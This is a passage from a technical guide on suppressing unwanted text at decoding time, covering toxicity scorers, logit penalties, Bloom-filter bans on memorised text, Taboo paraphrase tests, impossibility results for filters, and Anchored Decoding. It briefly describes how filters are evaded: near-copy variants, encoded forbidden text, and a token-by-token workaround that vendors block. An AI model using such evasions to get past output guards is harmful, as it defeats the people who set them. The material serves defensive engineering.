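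Newer classifiers still have this problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. It describes evidence that the API too often flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech, and that it misses hate that depends on background knowledge. The documentation for Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, warns of similar biases. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against using the same tool to label the training data and grade the result, as in Goodtriever's test of automatic labels.

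Some errors come from how a test feeds text to the judge. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so it would have missed any harmful content after that point. Welbl and colleagues found that cutting a continuation after a fixed number of tokens can leave a fragment of a harmless word that looks like an insult. They recommend longer samples that end with a complete sentence.

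For the story generator, people should label a sample of stories at every strength being considered, including stories that the judge passed. Checking only the flagged stories reveals false alarms but not the unwanted text that the judge missed.

### Scorers that change

Commercial toxicity scorers change over time, sometimes without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a well-known set of prompts with Perspective API in February 2023. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in the published data, scored before September 2020, to 11,676, although the text was identical.

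The changes affected comparisons as well as totals. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models on a public benchmark, one of OpenAI's models moved from 35th place to 23rd. The average maximum toxicity of a toxicity-reduction method that had appeared only months earlier dropped from 0.33 to 0.24. Anyone comparing a new method's fresh scores with the older published ones would have credited the method with an improvement that came from changes in the scorer.

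Scoring old and new outputs together keeps the comparison fair if the scorer has changed, so the outputs need to be kept along with their scores. Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend scoring a fixed control set of texts each time a new model joins a comparison. If the control scores have changed, every earlier result needs rescoring.

This will soon be impossible for Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, with no direct support for moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a historical reference. For new tests, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights. An operator can keep a copy of the weights and run the same version next year. Operators who use a language model as a judge also need to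 record its version, settings and full prompt.

### What access a penalty needs

| Kind of penalty | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| A fixed penalty on chosen tokens | A setting for token biases |
| Phrase matching or sentence embeddings | The candidates' logits at every step, and the text so far |
| Comparison of hidden states, or a store like Goodtriever's | The model's internal vectors as well |
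| Erasing tokens or beam search | Control of the whole decoding loop |
| Choosing among finished outputs | Only the text |

Commercial services mostly support the first and last rows. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a bias for individual tokens that ranges from −100 to 100, where −100 should amount to a ban. The bias doesn't depend on context, so a negative bias on "body" would penalise it in "student body" as much as in "dead body". The same interface can return the log-probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, but support for these settings varies by model.

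Reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, offer fewer decoding controls. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without it. The guide doesn't list token bias among the settings to remove, so developers should send a trial request to check whether a particular model accepts it.

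Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why log-probabilities had disappeared (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

Anthropic's models are also restrictive. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, that model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and has no top-k setting. Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the beginning of Claude Fable 5.1's answer. This prevents a slow workaround in which a program requests one token at a time, applies its own penalty, and sends the partial answer back to get the next token.

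With services like these, the operator can still generate several complete stories and keep the one least similar to the negative examples. OpenAI lets users request up to 128 answers at once and charges for all of them.

Open inference engines, which run models with downloadable weights, allow much more. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains how to add a program that changes the logits before sampling. vLLM loads the program at start-up, and each request can include its own settings, such as λ or a list of negative examples. vLLM includes the DRY penalty as a worked example. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* provides a common interface with adapters for the vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM engines.

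The vLLM interface gives the added program the logits and the tokens so far, which is enough for phrase matching or a method like DIESEL. The documented inputs don't include hidden states, so Avoidance Decoding or Goodtriever would require changes to the engine. The interface may also change, so the operator should pin the vLLM version and repeat the tests after an upgrade.

Serving many users at once creates two further problems. The engine processes requests in batches, so 64 simultaneous stories with five candidates each need 320 sentence embeddings at every step. The engine also reuses memory slots when requests end, so if the added program fails to reset a slot, one user's negative examples can affect another user's story. A simple check for this is to send two requests with different lists, one straight after the other.

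### Penalties on reasoning text

With a downloadable reasoning model, the operator controls both the intermediate text and the answer, and has to choose whether to penalise both or only the answer. Most commercial services don't offer this choice. OpenAI's reasoning models on Microsoft's platform return at most a summary of their reasoning, according to Microsoft's documentation, and Anthropic encrypts the reasoning of its recent Claude models.

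There are good reasons not to apply penalties to the model's reasoning. The model may need to name a subject in order to avoid it, as in "the user wants no ghosts, so the noise in the attic should be an owl". A topic penalty would penalize that sentence as if it were part of a ghost story, and a halting rule might end the request before the answer began. Reasoning also has to repeat names, numbers and intermediate results, which a penalty on similarity to earlier text could disrupt. If someone reads the reasoning to check what the model is doing, a penalty could make it harder to understand by filling it with euphemisms.

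On the other hand, a plan affects what follows. If the reasoning ends with "Mara opens the trunk and finds her brother's body", every later token depends on a context that includes that sentence. The penalty on the answer then has to work against a plan the model has already made, much as a ban on murder came too late for the stories that opened in a cellar. Reasoning that users can see also counts as output, whatever the answer contains.

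When the reasoning stays hidden, a reasonable default is to penalise only the answer. The program has to detect the marker that ends the reasoning and start its comparison there. If it embedded the reasoning too, the penalty would probably be weak from the first sentence of the story, just as it is late in a long response.

If plans keep leading to horror in the answers, the operator can check each finished plan before the answer begins and ask the model for a new one if the plan contains a murder. This adds time only when a plan is rejected, and it doesn't restrict the wording of the reasoning. To compare this method with a penalty on all the text, the operator should run both on the same three sets of prompts and on some problems with known answers, because damage to the reasoning may cause wrong answers before it affects the prose.

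## What suppression does and does not guarantee

"This generator doesn't write horror" can mean several things. A customer may take it as a promise that certain phrases never appear, that horror is rarer than before, that no story is ever frightening, or that the model knows nothing about the subject. Hard bans, soft penalties and halting rules keep some of these promises and not others:

| Promise | Hard ban | Soft penalty | Halting rule |
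|---|---|---|---|
| A listed string never appears | Yes, if the program checks the decoded text of every response | No | Only as a fallback when a ban leaves no candidates |
| Unwanted text becomes less likely | Usually, but the operator has to test it | Usually, but the operator has to test it | Yes, if a refusal replaces the whole response |
| The unwanted meaning never appears | No | No | No |
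| The model no longer holds the information | No | No | No |

Even with a hard ban, the operator has to decide which variants count as the same string, since "haunted-house", "Haunted House" and the two words split across a line break may all need to match. If the ban applies only to prompts that a gate catches, as in GUARD, the guarantee doesn't cover the prompts it misses.

At a single step, the exponential rule lowers the next token's average similarity to unwanted text, unless every candidate has the same score. This guarantee does not extend to a whole text. If the penalty replaces Mara's corpse with a letter, and letters in these stories usually come from a murderer, the full story could contain more horror. A halting rule on its own avoids this problem because it only replaces text with a refusal.

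### Why a soft penalty excludes nothing

With similarities between 0 and 1, the exponential rule leaves every candidate with at least exp(−λ) times its original probability. Suppose one story in ten would contain "haunted house" exactly once without the penalty, and the program penalizes only the token that completes the phrase. At λ = 5, exp(−λ) is 0.67%, so a million stories would still include at least 670 with the phrase.

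Even with greedy decoding, which has no randomness, the last word of a memorized phrase can be likely enough to remain the top choice despite the penalty. A cut-off such as top-k can remove a penalized token altogether, but the same token may be among the most likely in the next story.

A very large λ works as a ban for most purposes. This is reasonable for exact strings, where the score is reliably 0 or 1, but with an embedding model it would also ban text that the model wrongly scores as similar to the unwanted text.

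Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that methods which only reweight a model's outputs, including penalties at decoding time, leave every previously possible output possible. They also tested filters on a range of current models. As each filter chose among more outputs, the rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They used keywords to identify harmful outputs, so some of those that remained may have been harmless text containing those words.

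### Exact copies and near-copies

A hard ban can keep strings out of a model's output even when the banned list is enormous. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, used most of the repeated text in a model's training data as their list of negative examples. Their method, MemFree, stops the model from copying any run of ten tokens on the list. Before accepting each token, the program checks whether the last nine tokens plus the candidate are on the list. If they are, it sets the candidate's probability to zero and picks another.

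The training data, a public collection called the Pile, takes up about 800 gigabytes, far too much to search at every step. Ippolito and colleagues therefore stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can answer only one question: whether it has seen an item before. It works as follows:

1. The filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0.
2. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, here seven. Each one turns the sequence into a position in the row, and the program sets the bit at that position to 1.
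3. To check a sequence, the program calculates its seven positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, nobody ever added the sequence. If all seven are 1, the program treats the sequence as listed.

A Bloom filter never misses a sequence added to it, because adding the sequence sets its seven bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0. It does give false alarms when other sequences have set the same seven bits. A longer row of bits makes false alarms rarer. At the 1% false-alarm rate in these experiments, the filter needs just under ten bits per sequence, however long the sequence is. A 200-token story would have about two harmless tokens blocked, and the model can usually continue with another word.

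To save space, the filter held only sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. This reduced its size from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. Checking 10,000 sequences takes about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

Ippolito and colleagues then gave GPT-Neo, a model trained on the Pile, the openings of texts from its training data. The six-billion-parameter version continued more than 12,000 of them word for word without MemFree, and four with it. Those four each occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and so were not in the filter.

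The output was often still a close copy of the original. Ippolito and colleagues measured this by comparing the continuations with the originals using BLEU, which here runs from 0 to 1. They counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy, a threshold they chose by reading examples, but they also found memorized text below it. With MemFree, the average score stayed near 0.6 for models from 125 million to six billion parameters. This was a clear improvement for the larger models, which copied more without it. But 0.6 is still a lot of overlap, given that MemFree blocks every listed ten-token sequence. The test texts came from parts of the Pile that repeat often, so ordinary prompts should produce less copying.

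A ban on matching runs of ten tokens still allows 90% of a text to be copied, because the text can match nine tokens, change one, and match nine more. Most continuations needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass. The changes were often trivial, such as a spelling mistake, different punctuation or spacing, or "&" for "and". When the program blocks the expected token, the next most likely one is often a variant of the same word, and the model can then continue the passage it memorized.

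A ban can occasionally make unwanted text more likely. In 0.16% of cases, the continuation's similarity to the original was over 0.1 higher with MemFree than without it. Many of these continuations overlapped significantly with the original text.

Ippolito and colleagues found similar near-copies in the output of GitHub's code-completion tool, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In one case, Copilot reproduced a software licence with "redistribut" in place of "redistribute". Users who want the original can also ask for a superficially altered version.

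The filter also blocked useful text. In collections of reference summaries for scientific papers and US congressional bills, more than 86% of the summaries contained at least one blocked sequence. One contained the full name of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which a summary may have no good way to avoid. In a Russian collection the figure was 99.6%, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens cover only a few common words. Blocking only longer sequences would let more set phrases through, but also longer copies.

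### The same idea in other words

Near-copies keep most of the original wording, but an idea can also be conveyed without the obvious words, as in the party game Taboo. A player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on the card, and the others try to guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two language models play the game with 194 cards from the Italian version.

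The models were Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and each description could have up to 30 words. Candussio and colleagues compared descriptions written with no restrictions against four ways of avoiding the forbidden words:

- **Prompting.** The prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model not to use them or any word with the same root.
- **A ban set in advance.** Before the model started, the program banned every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related form.
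- **A ban during writing.** The model wrote freely until it completed a word. If the word had a forbidden root, the program went back to the start of that word and blocked the token that began it.
- **Internal steering.** The program located a feature for each forbidden word in the hidden states, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and pushed the hidden states away from those features. They tested this only on Gemma.

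A description passed if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target word itself. To see whether the meaning came across, each model read the descriptions and predicted the target. A prediction counted if the target's first token was among the ten most likely. These are the results for Gemma's descriptions:

| Method | Followed the rules | Gemma predicted the target | gpt-oss predicted the target |
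|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ban set in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Ban during writing | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The bans removed the words more reliably than prompting did, yet the descriptions written under the bans conveyed the target better than the prompted ones. Losing the obvious words still made them convey it less well than unrestricted descriptions, at least to Gemma. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the bans pushed the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while prompting made it overly cautious.

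The order was the same for human guessers, who identified the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a ban, 31.0% of those written with steering and 23.4% of those written with prompting. The samples were small, so the difference between bans (24 correct guesses out of 63) and prompting (15 out of 64) could be chance.

The results for gpt-oss are harder to interpret. Gemma, with reasoning switched off, predicted the target from 18.6% of gpt-oss's prompted descriptions and from over 24% of those written under a ban. But 17.5% of the descriptions written under a ban contained the target word, compared with 3.1% of the prompted ones. The models had not been told to avoid the target, and blocking its closest associates makes every remaining word more likely, including the target. Some of the increase in correct predictions may therefore come from these leaks rather than from paraphrase.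 Leaks can't explain the results for Gemma's own descriptions, since at most 3.6% of them contained the target.

Both models were small and often wrote poor clues. Gemma described semolina as a hard bump on the skin under one method and as a salty drop of liquid under another. About 16% of the descriptions that people saw were inappropriate in this way, so low guessing rates reflect the models' skill as much as the bans. People did far better with each other's descriptions, guessing 85% of the targets from carefully written ones, nearly all of which followed the rules. Banning five words evidently leaves plenty of ways to express the idea, and a more capable model should find more of them than Gemma did.

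The language also changed in 6% of the descriptions written under a ban and 45% of those written with steering. The program checked for Italian roots, so it would usually have missed a forbidden word in English. An operator who lists phrases in one language should test whether the output switches to another.

Unlike a story generator's prompt, the game's prompt asks the model to convey the idea that the forbidden words express. The experiment shows that a model can convey an unwanted meaning without using the banned words, but not how often horror would return in a story that nobody asked to be frightening.

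### Limits on filtering by meaning

Banning words can leave the meaning intact, and DIESEL's halting rule does not reliably block it either. The rule stops generation only when every candidate has a similarity above 0.4 to some description. If four candidates score 0.45 and the fifth scores 0.39, generation continues, and the program may still choose one of the four. A stricter program would discard every candidate above 0.4 and stop when none remained. It could then guarantee that the text never scores above 0.4 at any point, but not that the text avoids the unwanted meaning, because embedding models often place a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase.

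Several theoretical results suggest that no scorer can close the gap completely, although they apply to ordinary text less directly than their titles imply.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, such as "contains no word from this list", from semantic ones, such as "gives no instructions for breaking the law". A program can check a syntactic rule by looking for a pattern. For semantic rules, the paper starts with computer code written by a model, where meaning can be defined exactly as what the code does when it runs. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A filter that judges code by its behaviour must therefore make mistakes or sometimes fail to give an answer.

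Real computers have limited memory and real outputs have limited length, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't strictly apply. They offer a second argument for outputs of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded, provided the reader can decode it, and that the model can apply any code the user describes. For any harmless text and any forbidden one of the same length, some code turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. A story about a wedding could then be a murder story in code, and a filter without information about which codes the reader has can't rule this out. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing.

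This strong conclusion follows from a strong definition. It matters if the user and the model can agree on a code, which is a real concern for dangerous information. It has little bearing on a story generator whose readers want to read the stories as written. They would read a story about a wedding as a wedding story, even if some code could turn it into a horror story.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what filters can detect in a reasonable amount of time. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a long computation to open. Under that assumption, for every language model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs. This holds even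 if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show that any chatbot in use is like this. Ball and colleagues describe the models in their main theorem, a related result on filtering prompts, as contrived, but argue that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to practical attacks. They also point out that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Most readers can recognize a horror story, so the difficulty there is building a scorer that matches their judgement. The theorem is more relevant to outputs with consequences that nobody can foresee by reading them, such as a complicated business plan.

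A later paper, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), defines an exact guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It proves that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives the correct answer in finitely many steps. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and a program can check for them in one pass through the text. Rules about what arbitrary programs do are undecidable, as is a rule against false statements of arithmetic. For an undecidable rule, any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

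These results are less discouraging when outputs have a maximum length. The number of possible texts is then finite, so an exact guard exists in principle as a very large table listing whether each text breaks the rule. But if the rule is undecidable, no general method can construct this table for every maximum length.

Amer and colleagues also show that a guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. A finite set of texts can account for 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. The theorem therefore gives no minimum for the average error. A low average error also doesn't protect against someone who searches for the texts the guard gets wrong.

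The main obstacle for the story generator is that an exact guard needs an exact rule, and nobody has written one for horror. A program can perfectly enforce a rule like "block text with cosine similarity above 0.4", but that isn't the rule the operator wants.

Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate and stating the kind of use and adversary it covers. For example, an operator might promise that human readers will find horror in fewer than one story in 1,000 when prompts resemble those in the test set and no user is trying to provoke it. About 3,000 consecutive test stories without horror could support that promise. If a model also takes actions, such as sending messages or deleting files, a program that can see and stop every action can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions. This is safer than judging the text that requests them.

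### What remains in the weights

None of these methods removes what a model has learned, because they don't change its weights. This matters most for "unlearning" systems such as GUARD. Deng and colleagues cite European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted, as one reason for such work. GUARD can stop a model from repeating someone's data, but it doesn't remove that data from the weights.

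The MUSE benchmark, which supplied the news articles for GUARD's tests, includes a measure of this called PrivLeak. It uses a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in the model's training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen. The benchmark compares the forbidden articles with articles the model never saw, and compares the result with that of a model retrained without the forbidden articles. A score of 0 means the forbidden articles stand out no more than they do in the retrained model.

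| Version of Llama 2 7B | PrivLeak (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 0.0 |
| Filtering of finished outputs | −99.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | −99.6 |
| GUARD | 109.6 |

A large negative score means that the model still assigns the forbidden articles higher probability than articles it was not trained on. Filtering finished outputs left the score unchanged because a filter doesn't alter the model's probabilities. GUARD's large positive score means that the forbidden articles became less probable than articles the model was not trained on. This can also expose them, since an observer who finds that certain articles are unusually improbable can infer that someone has suppressed them.

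Deng and colleagues reply that the measure is unreliable because the result can vary with how the benchmark divides the articles, and because the two groups may differ in date and content, which can produce false signs of leakage. They also note that several methods that retrain the model have similar scores, such as 109.4 for one and 105.8 for another.

The criticism of the measure is reasonable, and the exact value of 109.6 probably means little. But the argument that this isn't forgetting doesn't depend on PrivLeak. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without GUARD, which restores the original model, with its PrivLeak of −99.8 and its full ability to recite the articles. The model also runs unsuppressed whenever the gate misses a prompt. Suppression at decoding time is adequate only if the operator controls every way of running the model, so it can't protect information in a model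 whose weights are public.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the text

A program needs a different point of reference to guarantee anything about text that nobody has listed. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a second language model and is designed to reduce copying of protected books. This second model, called the safe model, was trained only on text in the public domain or under open licences. The main model, called the risky model, was trained on almost anything, including protected books. The program uses the risky model for its quality but limits how far the output can move away from the safe model.

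The limit is near access-freeness, a criterion from 2023. It requires that, for every prompt, the KL divergence of the system's distribution over whole texts from the safe model's be at most K. The operator chooses K. At K = 0 the two distributions are identical, and a larger K allows more of the risky model's behaviour.

A program can't calculate this for all possible texts, but the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The program can therefore divide the budget among the tokens. At each step, it chooses the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within the budget for that step. The solution is

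p*(v) = p_safe(v)^w · p_risky(v)^(1−w) / Z,

which amounts to a weighted average of the two models' logits. If the models already agree well enough, w is 0 and the program samples from the risky model. If they disagree strongly, w rises until the result fits the budget. When a risky model starts to recite a book, it becomes almost certain of each next word, while the safe model has no reason to expect that word. He and colleagues found that such large disagreements were most common after openings from protected books.

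When the models agree at a step, the program saves the unused part of the budget for later. It also reduces the budget at the start if the risky model assigns the prompt a suspiciously high probability, since copying tends to begin early in a continuation.

What a given K rules out depends on how unlikely the protected text is under the safe model. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%. The whole passage then has a probability of about exp(−599). With a budget of 0.5 per token, K is 100, and the definition of KL divergence implies that the system can reproduce the passage at most 17% of the time:

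P(copy) ≤ (K + log 2) / 599 = 100.7 / 599 ≈ 0.17

This is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be far lower. With a budget of about 3 per token, the limit reaches 100% and rules out nothing. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token, so at the upper end of that range, any reduction in copying is observed in experiments but not guaranteed. They also describe a version that limits how much more likely any single text can become. With K = 100 in that version, the probability of the passage is at most exp(100 − 599), which is effectively zero. In their tests, this version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

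The guarantee assumes that the safe model's training data contains none of the protected text, including copies that someone has posted under a false licence. The program needs the logits of both models, which rules out most commercial services. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens, or the program must use a slower version that works on individual bytes. The guarantee is relative to what the safe model would write after the same prompt, so if the prompt contains a protected passage, both the safe model and the combined system may copy it. He and colleagues stress that meeting the criterion does not certify that an output is free of copyright infringement.

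They tested the method on openings from 16 novels under US copyright, using six measures of copying. For each method, they looked for the best quality among settings that removed at least 75% of the extra copying, meaning the difference between the risky and safe models. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they trained for the purpose, as the safe one:

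| Method | Factual accuracy (0–1) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model and leaves the others unchanged. MemFree reached the 75% level with only one of six pairs of models, but this test put it at a disadvantage by drawing its list from a single retrieved passage for each prompt.

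Generation with Anchored Decoding took only about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because the safe model is much smaller. That figure excludes training the safe model, which He and colleagues did on 169.5 billion tokens of openly licensed text. An operator can reuse the safe model, but only for purposes that suit its training data.

A penalty based on negative examples gives no comparable guarantee, because it starts from the model that memorized the protected text. With similarities between 0 and 1, the exponential rule keeps the output within a KL divergence of λ per token from that model. Text that resembles none of the examples is not penalized and usually becomes more likely. Under Anchored Decoding, by contrast, a passage that the safe model would almost never write uses up budget whether or not anyone listed it.

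He and colleagues suggest that the same approach could enforce other restrictions, such as keeping a model to permitted subjects. For the story generator, the safe model would be one trained only on stories without horror. The guarantee would be much weaker than it is for copying. A model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage from a novel it wasn't trained on, but horror uses ordinary words and sentences, so a model trained only on gentle stories could still write some. If 1% of the safe model's stories were frightening, a budget of K = log(100), or about 4.6 for the whole story, would allow every story to be frightening. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.023 per token, less than a quarter of the smallest budget that He and colleagues tried.
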